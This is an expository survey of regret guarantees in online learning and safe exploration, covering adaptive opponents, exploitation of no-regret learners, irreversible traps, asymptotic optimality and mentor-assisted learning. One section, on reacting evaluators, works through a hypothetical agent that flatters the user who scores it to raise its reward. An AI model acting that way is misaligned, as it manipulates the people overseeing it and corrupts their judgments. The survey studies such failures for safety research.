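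The bound improves with more assumptions about the opponent. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains policy regret of order √T in games where neither player sees the full state, and proves that no learner can improve on this rate. The opponent remembers the learner's last m policies, and its response changes smoothly with them. It also follows the same reaction rule throughout, while the 2012 adversary may change its rule in every round. The learner again keeps each policy for a long stretch, but now drops it early if the data contradict the model used to choose it.

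*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory and instead limits the total size of the adversary's reactions to order √T. Tit for Tat exceeds this limit, because it can change the learner's payoff by 3 or 4 points in every round.

The comparators so far repeat a single action, but good play in a repeated game often depends on what the other player just did. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows comparators that respond to the history and change over time. Two players who both use Tit for Tat have sublinear regret against these comparators, although their external regret is linear. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret of this kind is possible only if the comparator changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories.

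Limiting memory to the last round isn't enough here, because players can store information in their own moves. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round never forgives a single defection, although it remembers only one round. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past moves to fade exponentially. This condition also excludes strict Tit for Tat, because no past move may rule out an action completely. A version that occasionally makes the wrong move can satisfy the condition.

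### Following one expert for longer

De Farias and Megiddo's earlier paper, *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, applies the idea of long trials to experts that can be arbitrary strategies. Its Strategic Experts Algorithm runs in phases.

1. In phase i, pick an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise pick the expert with the highest average payoff so far.
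2. Follow this expert for n rounds, where n is the number of phases in which it has had control, including this one.
3. Update the expert's average with the payoffs from these rounds, and start the next phase.

Suppose the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", the opponent is Tit for Tat, and the algorithm starts with the defector. The first trial of cooperation usually comes after a defection, lasts one round and earns 0. The second lasts two rounds and earns 0 and 3, which raises the cooperator's average to 1, still slightly below the defector's. The third earns 0, 3 and 3, which raises the cooperator's average to 1.5 and puts it ahead. The cooperator would never have pulled ahead if every trial had lasted one round. But exploration becomes rare so quickly that the expected number of cooperation trials reaches three only around phase 616, after nearly 190,000 rounds.

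De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees that hold in the long run, with no rate of convergence. Under the first, which needs no assumptions, the algorithm's average payoff is at least as high as the average that any expert earned while in control. This can be a low standard, because an expert may have earned little after other experts had already changed the opponent's behaviour for the worse. Under the second, the algorithm does as well as the best expert would have done alone. This requires a "flexible" opponent, meaning that each expert's average payoff over a long enough stretch approaches a value that doesn't depend on what happened before.

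Their counterexample shows why some such assumption is necessary. In Matching Pennies, where a player wins or loses 1 in each round, an opponent flips fair coins for s rounds, then lets the learner win every later round only if the learner's first s moves matched a secret string. An expert that knows the string wins almost every round. With s = 20, a learner without the string has about one chance in a million of guessing it and never gets another attempt.

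Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extend the method to infinitely many experts, one for each program, with a prior weight w of 2^(−length). Their learner judges programs by the losses they incur while in control, unlike AIXItl, which admits programs based on proofs. It also puts a growing limit on the programs' computing time, so that it can run on a computer. Period t lasts t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so periods don't reach two rounds until period 65,536, or three rounds until after period 43 million. While periods last one round, defecting against Tit for Tat still looks better to the learner than cooperating.

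The excess loss over T rounds is at most of order (1/w)^22 + ln(1/w) × T^(9/10). Even for a 10-bit program, the first term is about 10^66. Poland and Hutter can lower the exponent of T only by raising the exponent of 1/w. They consider the bound irrelevant in practice except for small classes of experts, and doubt that the learner would do much better than the bound suggests.

This bound also compares the learner with each expert only on the actual history, so any permanent damage the learner has done lowers the experts' scores too. For the bound to describe what an expert could have achieved alone, the environment must be "finitely controllable", meaning that the best expert can bring it from any state to an optimal one within a fixed number of steps. Tit for Tat qualifies, because one cooperative move restores its cooperation. If recovery at time t takes t consecutive good moves, however,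 the learner's exploration keeps interrupting them, and the learner almost surely ends up stuck in the bad state.

### When the evaluator reacts

Ignoring reactions, a defect in the cases so far, may be an advantage when the person reacting also scores the agent. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano considers an agent that chooses an output y and then learns a payoff function f, which scores every possible output. If a user supplies f after seeing the effects of y, y may have changed the user's judgment. "Does as well as the best algorithm" can then mean two things.

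1. The payoff functions stay as they were, and the comparator's outputs get the scores that those functions assign. An agent that aims at this predicts f and chooses the output with the highest expected score.
2. The payoff function depends on the output. The agent predicts a separate f for each output and chooses the output that would score highest under its own f.

Suppose the agent can write an honest report or a flattering one, and flattery makes the user more generous to both:

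| | Score of the honest report | Score of the flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| User's standards after an honest report | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| User's standards after a flattering report | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under the first reading, the agent compares scores within a row, and the honest report scores higher in both rows. Under the second reading, it compares 0.70 with 0.90 and flatters the user. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure, because defecting does better against any fixed move by the opponent, but cooperating does better when the comparison includes the opponent's reaction.

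Christiano writes that guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for AI control. He doesn't explain why they seem more useful, but the example suggests it is because the agent gets no credit for influencing its evaluator under the first reading.

The protection is incomplete, though, because the first reading removes the reward for changing the user's standards but doesn't penalize an agent that has changed them. If the flattered user would give the honest report 0.50 instead of 0.95, flattery scores higher in the second row. An agent that always flatters then has no regret under the first reading, because its record contains only a flattered user's scores. The second reading is narrower than policy regret, because it counts an output's effect on its own score but not on later rounds.

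### Opponents who exploit the learner

An opponent who knows that the learner keeps its external regret low can exploit this. The standard example is from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019). Each cell below lists the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

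If the opponent announces a fixed mix of Top and Bottom and the learner gives its best reply, the most the opponent can earn on average is 0, which is the game's Stackelberg value. When Bottom is more likely than Top, the learner plays Middle and the opponent gets −2. Otherwise the opponent averages at most 0 in every column.

Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total so far, and the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

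- In the first half the learner plays Left, and the opponent earns nothing. The totals are then 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.
- After 50 rounds of Bottom, the total for Left has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right.
- Middle now earns 1 per round, but it needs the rest of the game to make up for the first half. The learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 900.

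The learner's total is 0, and no fixed action would have earned more on the same record, so its external regret is zero. Deng and colleagues prove that in long games the same trick works against every "mean-based" learner, including Hedge. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total is well below the best. Braverman, Mao and colleagues had found the effect in auctions in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). A seller can take almost the entire value of its goods by giving them away in early rounds and overcharging later, because a mean-based buyer keeps paying when its bids have done well in total.

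The missing safeguard is low swap regret. Swap regret compares the learner with every rule of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead", where each action can have a different replacement. In the example it is 450, because the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays, so once it starts playing Right, it quickly learns from the new record that Middle is better. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with sublinear swap regret. Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove the converse, that if a learner lacks this guarantee, an opponent can exploit it in some game.

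Swap regret must be very small before it protects the learner. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which the Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner's payoffs from its two actions differ by at most 0.01. A learner with average swap regret of 0.01 can keep choosing the worse action, which gives the opponent 1 per round. Hartline also notes that sublinear swap regret isn't enough when players have private information or a game unfolds over several moves. Swap regret doesn't help against Tit for Tat either, because it still evaluates alternatives against the moves the opponent actually made, so a learner that always defects has zero swap regret.

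With several learners, the protection can fail even if each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of an online marketplace. If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player result would apply. But competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that have low swap regret and need no shared randomness. When all the sellers use them, the owner gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy over time.

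These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is a set of strategies from which no seller gains by deviating alone. No efficient method for this is known in general. Collina and colleagues prove that the difficulty is unavoidable, because any efficient algorithms that gave the sellers both this joint protection and low external regret could also be used to compute Nash equilibria efficiently.

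## What does the guarantee say when a mistake cannot be undone?

A learner that has defected against Tit for Tat can restore cooperation by cooperating once. Other environments contain traps, which are states from which a learner can never regain good performance. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early account of AIXI, gives a simple example. In the first round, an agent chooses 0 or 1 with no information about where each choice leads. One leads to heaven, where every round gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to hell, where every round gives a reward of 0, regardless of what the agent does later.

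An agent that chooses wrongly has a regret of T after T rounds. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret against the best policy here, just as no learner could guarantee sublinear policy regret against the adversary that forever punished one choice of first action. Learning what reward the other action would have given doesn't help, because the agent learns it after making the only choice that matters.

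### Assumptions that make mistakes affordable

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sort earlier work by how it avoids the problem. (They themselves let the agent ask a mentor for help.) Most proofs assume that the agent can make up for any error:

- If losses are bounded and actions have no lasting effects, a wrong choice costs at most 1. This rules out single actions with an enormous cost.
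- If the environment resets every 1,000 rounds, a wrong choice costs at most 1,000, and the agent can choose correctly after the reset. This rules out damage that outlasts a reset. Putting a self-driving car back at the start of its route doesn't undo a crash.
- If the agent can get from any state to any other within 50 rounds, a wrong choice costs about 50 once the agent knows the way back. This rules out traps.

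The "flexible" opponents of de Farias and Megiddo and the "finitely controllable" environments of Poland and Hutter are assumptions of the same kind.

Another approach is to give the agent a policy known to be safe, but this isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues add a third action to the example, which pays 0 and leaves the agent at the starting point. The agent can avoid hell forever by taking this action, but it still doesn't know which of the other actions leads to heaven. If it always takes the safe action, its regret is T.

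### Restarting the comparator from the agent's own state

A less visible way around the problem is to change what regret measures. Write s_t and a_t for the agent's state and action in round t, r for the reward, and s′_t for the state that a comparator π would have reached by acting from the beginning. We can then define regret in two ways:

regret from a common start = Σ r(s′_t, π(s′_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)

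regret from the agent's own states = Σ r(s_t, π(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t).

Suppose an agent chooses hell and stays there for a million rounds. Its regret is 1,000,000 if the comparator only shares its starting state, but 1 if the comparator is placed in the agent's current state each round. In the second case, the agent loses 1 in the first round, and from then on the comparator is in hell too. Some papers use long-term value instead of the reward in a single round, but Plaut and colleagues point out that these papers usually scale this value to at most 1, so a catastrophe still adds no more than 1 to the regret.

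*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls this way of counting "fairer", because an agent shouldn't be blamed much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to get it right. That is reasonable if the aim is to grade the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't help anyone who has to live with the result. The measure also gives the same small penalty to an agent that ignored a clear warning.

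### Asymptotic optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this kind of comparison to define what it means to learn any computable environment. The value of a policy is its discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that both definitions count an agent as optimal once its own actions have led it into an inescapable hell.

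Even so, the definitions are hard to satisfy. Suppose "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, one more long run would make "down" pay 1 forever. A deterministic agent that has stopped making such runs never discovers this, so it fails in the second environment. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function.

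Weak asymptotic optimality is possible under ordinary geometric discounting, though not for a computable deterministic agent. Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts a burst of random actions in round n with probability 1/n, or about 14 bursts in the first million rounds. The bursts get longer and rarer, but new ones keep occurring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later proved strong asymptotic optimality for Inq, a randomized agent with a bounded planning horizon that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

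*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that getting from asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret from a common start requires well-behaved discounting and a "recoverable" environment. In a recoverable environment, the value lost by following the worst policy for t rounds before switching to the best one goes to zero as t grows. Without recoverability, even a policy that is optimal under discounting can have linear regret. For example, an agent might have to choose irreversibly between a reward of 0.5 in every round and a reward of 1 now followed by 0.4 in every later round. If it gives each round half the weight of the one before, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.7. It therefore takes the second option and gets 0.1 less than the first would have given it in every later round.

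### Agents that try everything

An agent that keeps exploring can satisfy its optimality criterion by ending up in a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment where its value doesn't approach the maximum of 1, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated".

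An event stays accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. For example, a robot might pass the same cliff every day.

1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only n times and then never again. Imagine a second environment that is identical until someone carries out the plan for the (n + 1)th time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second one it passes up a perfect future again and again, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.
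2. Each time, it escapes the event with probability at most 1 − ε. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of escaping is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000, and it goes to zero.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never be sure without jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions by trying, even when the attempt could be fatal.

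Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement: the agent only has to do as well as it can from where it is. They prove a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about situations that recur in a positive fraction of all rounds. The assumption that the agent's value stays away from 1 is needed because an agent whose reward stays near the maximum forever has no reason to explore further. The three agents that Cohen and colleagues review, including Inq, try everything even without this assumption.

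The theorem has no time limit, so destruction could come after a billion years. Being "incapacitated" can also be harmless, since a chess program that has no way to destroy itself counts as incapacitated and still works well. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would be unable to destroy itself only if it had lost most of its abilities. They compare this to a mental hospital that takes away patients' pens.

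The theorem's most important assumption is that the agent must do well in every computable environment, including one where the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to eternal bliss. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding such environments, or by letting the agent treat them as too improbable to act on. AIXI does the latter. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other has a 50% prior probability of never paying, and otherwise pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent has tried it in round 100 without success, the probability that it never pays is about 99%, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46. A Bayesian agent then gives up for good, even though the action might start to pay in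 round 101. This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues regard its behaviour as reasonable in light of their theorem. How much danger it avoids depends on its prior.

### Learning when to abstain

An agent that can always decline to act has a safe action, like the one added to Heaven or Hell, so it needs evidence about when acting is worthwhile. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) takes this evidence from familiar cases. In each round the agent sees an input, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Committing runs an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well on one fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. There is no mentor, and the comparator makes the better choice for each input.

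One careless commitment can make the expected regret infinite. Suppose the chance that an input lies farther than R from the familiar input is 1/R for every R above 1, so the average distance is infinite. If committing gives a reward of 1 − L × distance, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once. The regret in any single run is still finite, and if the average distance were finite, the expected loss from the first commitment would be finite too.

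Caution doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, every input is 10,000 units away, and L = 1. Committing might give a reward of 1 every time or −9,999 every time. An agent that never commits has a regret of 10,000 in the good case, and an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least 9,999 in the bad case. Any agent's expected regret is therefore about 5,000 or more in one of the two cases. This is the same problem as Heaven or Hell, except that the agent can also wait, which gives it no information.

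Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input and cut it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. Abstain on every input that falls outside these cubes.
3. Commit on the others and keep a record of the rewards in each cube. When the record shows that committing in a cube does harm, abstain there for good.

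The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × p(ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and p(ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T away. For any fixed distribution this probability goes to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear. It may go to zero slowly. With the distribution above, the agent still abstains on up to 7% of its inputs in a game of a million rounds.

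The number of dimensions matters even more. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an average regret of 1% takes a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs and 10^24 rounds with ten-dimensional ones. The logarithms make this much worse. An agent that never commits has regret of at most T. With the constants set to 1, the bound's first term alone exceeds T until about 24 million rounds in one dimension and about 10^390 rounds in ten. Liaw and Plaut note that the bound is most meaningful in low dimensions, and that the algorithm needs to know L and σ.

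The algorithm also has no fixed threshold for catastrophe. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so a single commitment can cause a loss of nearly 14. The algorithm makes no adjustment if a loss of 10 would destroy the machine, and it allows even larger losses in longer games. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, and suggest traps as a better model of irreparable errors.

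### Evidence before commitment

In Ho's control problem, deliberate experiments raised the worst peak. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks whether safety rules leave room for any useful experiment. A controller must keep the probability of any safety violation below a small limit in every environment that was plausible at the start. Its regret is measured against a safe controller that knows the true environment. Commitment is the first action that would leave no safe continuation if some alternative environment were the true one. The controller needs evidence against that alternative before it commits, because the result of the committing action comes too late to justify it.

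Suppose a device is either healthy or worn. A command of size u, between 0 and 1, earns u. On a worn device it also uses up u² of a thermal reserve of 1, while a healthy device doesn't heat up. After each command, a sensor reads u plus noise if the device is worn and only noise if it is healthy. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the device is known to be healthy, a controller can give commands of 1 and earn 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the controller must allow for a worn device, it can give commands of 0.01, which earn 100 and would use up the whole reserve on a worn device.

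To earn more, the controller needs evidence that the device is healthy. We measure this evidence as the expected change in the logarithm of the odds. A command of size u provides u²/2 units of evidence, so u² determines both how much the controller learns and how much it risks. Before commitment, the controller can collect at most 0.5 units, however it spreads its commands, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1. Suppose the limit on the probability of a violation is 1/T², or one in 100 million. Saligrama's lower bound on regret then disappears only when the evidence reaches 2 ln T − ln 2, or 17.7 units, which corresponds to odds of 50 million to 1. With 0.5 units, the regret on a healthy device is at least about 3,000. The required evidence grows with the length of the game, T, but the available evidence doesn't, so every controller that meets the safety limit has linear regret.

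Saligrama notes that a lasting direct measurement of the safety margin can remove the obstacle. In the example, the controller could use up half the reserve of a possibly worn device with one command, then wait while a second sensor reads the remaining reserve every round. If this sensor is as noisy as the first, a few hundred readings are enough to tell the two devices apart with the required certainty, and the controller loses a few hundred units of reward.

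Saligrama also proves that a controller can approach the performance of the informed controller if it can repeat a safe experiment that stays informative. In the example, a vehicle with brakes of unknown strength has to stop before a wall, and the reward is the speed at which it begins to brake. Suppose the wall is 50 metres away and the brakes can slow the vehicle by between 4 and 8 metres per second each second. The controller starts at 20 metres per second, which is safe even with the weakest brakes. It brakes as hard as it can, takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration and returns to the start. As the measurements accumulate, it raises the speed to the highest value that is safe for the weakest brakes still consistent with the data. If the brakes are the strongest possible, this speed approaches 28 metres per second. The regret over T stops is of order √(T log T), because every stop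 tests the brakes and leaves the vehicle intact for the next one.

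## Does comparison with a trusted mentor make learning safe?

In Heaven or Hell, the learner can find the right way by asking someone who knows it one question, though no safe experiment would reveal it. A mentor is such a person, or any other trusted policy that the learner can consult. If the learner asked in every round, the mentor would make every decision, so a useful guarantee has to limit the number of questions as well as the harm. The comparator is usually the mentor, but in the first result below it is the best possible policy.

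### Delegating single decisions

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets an agent hand single decisions to an advisor. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees which action it was. The environment is one of N Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and each of the N hypotheses also describes how the advisor behaves. In every state, the advisor has to meet two conditions:

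- It takes only actions that keep the best long-run reward within reach, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes a best long-run action with a probability above some number ε.

The advisor can otherwise be quite bad. In an environment without traps, an advisor that picks among ten actions at random qualifies with ε = 0.09. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would choose its actions at random, and its regret would grow linearly. The agent therefore learns which actions are safe from the advisor, and which ones are good from its own observations.

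1. Start with equal belief in all N hypotheses.
2. Every m rounds, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and plan to follow the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, check the remaining hypotheses. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking this action in this state, take it. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the beliefs after each round, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

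Suppose the agent in Heaven or Hell draws the hypothesis that the first action is the good one. The advisor would never take that action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes the first action, which rules out the other hypothesis, so the agent never has to delegate again and has zero regret.

Delegations are generally rare because each one is informative. The agent usually delegates when hypotheses with a total probability of at least η imply that the advisor never takes the planned action, while others, also with a total probability of at least η, imply that the advisor takes it with a probability above ε. Watching the advisor helps the agent tell these two groups apart. Since the initial uncertainty is only ln N, the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε). The danger is that the agent, in discarding hypotheses, discards the true one,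 which has a probability of at most about ηN.

Kosoy weights a reward t rounds away by γ^t, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). When the parameters m and η are tuned to H, the total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the agent delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million rounds, ignoring constants, the agent loses about 3% of the reward and delegates about 32 times.

The ignored factors are large, however. The bound on average regret is proportional to

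(N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (c + 1))^(1/4) × H^(−1/4),

where A is the number of actions and c is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward an ordinary, non-fatal mistake costs. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and c = 9, the first factor is about 146. Even if the remaining constant is 1, the bound is useless until the horizon exceeds 460 million rounds. Hedge's regret depends on the logarithm of the number of comparators, but this bound grows faster than N itself.

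### One policy, or one for each horizon

If a fixed policy has any chance of entering a trap, its expected regret grows linearly. With a 1% chance of ending up in a trap where the reward per round is 0 instead of 1, expected regret over T rounds is about T/100 for large T. Kosoy avoids linear regret by using a different policy for each horizon. If the policy for a horizon of H rounds enters a trap with probability 1/√H, traps add at most √H to its expected regret, or 1,000 over a million rounds. No single policy in this family has sublinear regret if it runs forever, but a designer who knows how long the agent will run can choose the policy for that horizon.

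Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, object that Kosoy's theorem is not a no-regret result, because it relates regret to the discount factor and doesn't imply that average regret goes to zero over time. They are right about the theorem. At H = 1,000,000, a reward ten million rounds away has a weight of about 0.005%, so the agent could do badly from then on without violating the bound. But Kosoy has said that her theorems work about equally well when rewards count fully up to a fixed horizon and not at all afterwards. Such a bound would have the same form as the one Plaut and colleagues prove, since their algorithm is also tuned to a known number of rounds. The more lasting difference is that Kosoy's theorem requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

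### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses the mentor as the comparator. In each round, the agent sees an input x_t, described by n numbers, and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

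A product is much less forgiving than an average. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% in each round loses only 0.0001 per round, but it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. If it loses 0.01 per round, its total loss is √T, which would be a respectable regret for Hedge, and its chance of getting through is about 10^(−44). Sublinear regret is therefore not enough. Writing m_t for the mentor's action on input x_t, Plaut and colleagues define regret as

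R_T = ln Π μ_t(x_t, m_t) − ln Π μ_t(x_t, y_t),

and they require its expected value to be subconstant, so that the total goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of survival is about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the mentor's on the same inputs.

The agent never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, because a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to more than one input. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

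|μ_t(x, mentor's action for x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If the agent treats x the way the mentor treated x′, it loses at most L times the distance between x and x′. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a mentor has said that it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent sees an otherwise identical spot of 3.1 mm. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring the second spot adds at most 0.01 to the risk. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for sizes in millimetres, and it could hold only if the input were described by numbers that place the two spots far apart. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Plaut and colleagues prove that without it the agent can't avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

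### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalization and a perfect mentor aren't enough either. Suppose the inputs are random points between 0 and 1. We cut this interval into f equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action has no risk. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section, but its risk rises towards the middle at the maximum rate, L, and averages L/(4f).

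An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks Q questions and Q is much smaller than f, it has to guess in most rounds and is wrong half the time, so its regret over T rounds is about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

Using fewer sections makes each wrong guess more dangerous, but it also lets the agent ask about a larger share of them. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to f = √(QT), which gives a lower bound of order L√(T/(Q + 1)).

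With L = 1 and a million rounds, an agent that asks 10,000 questions faces 100,000 sections. It knows at most a tenth of them, so its regret is at least about 1.1 and its chance of survival is about one in three. With 1,000 questions, its chance of survival falls to about 2%. The mentor would certainly have survived in both cases. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the ratio T/Q grows without limit, and catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case.

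In this construction, the mentor's policy makes one arbitrary choice per section, so it gets more complicated as the game gets longer. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class in which ordinary online learning is possible. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed.

### Hedge plus asking about the unfamiliar

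The algorithm combines two safeguards, neither of which would be enough alone.

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and run Hedge on it. In each round, Hedge proposes an action.
2. With a small probability, ask the mentor anyway, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. If the record has no input within a distance r at which the mentor took the proposed action, ask the mentor, follow the answer and add it to the record.
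4. Otherwise take the proposed action.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, where a mistake is an action that differs from the mentor's. The third step limits the damage from each mistake to L × r, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in a similar case.

With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, r is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. If L = 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. The agent asks about 100,000 random questions to train Hedge and another 10,000 about unfamiliar inputs. With n-dimensional inputs and T rounds, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the agent asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions.

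The final version of the follow-up work, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improves the second rate. Plaut and colleagues use the fact that some policy in the class predicts the mentor perfectly, namely the mentor's own. Hedge can then manage with fewer random questions. The regret becomes T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of questions T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds:

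| Inputs | Version | Regret | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | original | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 dimension | final | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 dimensions | original | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 dimensions | final | 0.53 | 53% |

In ten dimensions, the mentor has to answer in more than half of all rounds, which doesn't save much work, and the guarantee still allows the agent's chance of survival to be 40% lower than the mentor's. Multiplying the regret by the logarithm of a million, about 14, makes the ten-dimensional guarantees meaningless. To bring the rate of questions down to 1%, the final version needs about 100 million rounds in one dimension and 10^44 in ten, and an X-ray image has far more than ten dimensions.

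The figures also depend on fixing T in advance. Plaut and colleagues mention the standard trick for an unknown T, which is to restart the algorithm with a horizon twice as long whenever the old one runs out. But restarting can't undo the risk the agent has already taken. In one dimension, a first stretch of 100 rounds has a regret of about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for a million rounds planned from the start. Kosoy's distinction therefore applies here too, because the total risk shrinks towards zero only if the policy is tuned to the horizon.

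### From survival to reward

Regret as defined above evaluates the mentor's performance on the agent's own inputs, so an agent incurs little regret for getting into a bad state. For Markov decision processes, Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the total rewards that the mentor and the agent earn when both start from the same state.

The assumptions carry over, except that local generalization now concerns where actions lead. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states must differ from those under the action the mentor would take in the current state by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent has to see the full state, know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and measure distances between states exactly, but it doesn't need to see any rewards.

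The proof inserts an intermediate quantity, which is the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the states that the agent reached. This splits the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in its own states minus the reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's states are.
- Action-based regret is the reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states minus the agent's actual reward. It measures how much worse the agent's actions are.

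The action-based part of the regret is at most the number of mistakes, since a mistake reduces the reward by at most 1 in the round where it happens. The bound on the state-based part comes from the survival guarantee. The agent never sees the payoffs μ, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every definition of "catastrophe" at once. The proof uses definitions based on the probability of moving into a given set of states. The guarantee then implies that the agent's chances of being in any such set stay close to the mentor's. The difference between their states can reduce the reward by at most one unit per round, so the state-based regret is at most T times the survival regret.

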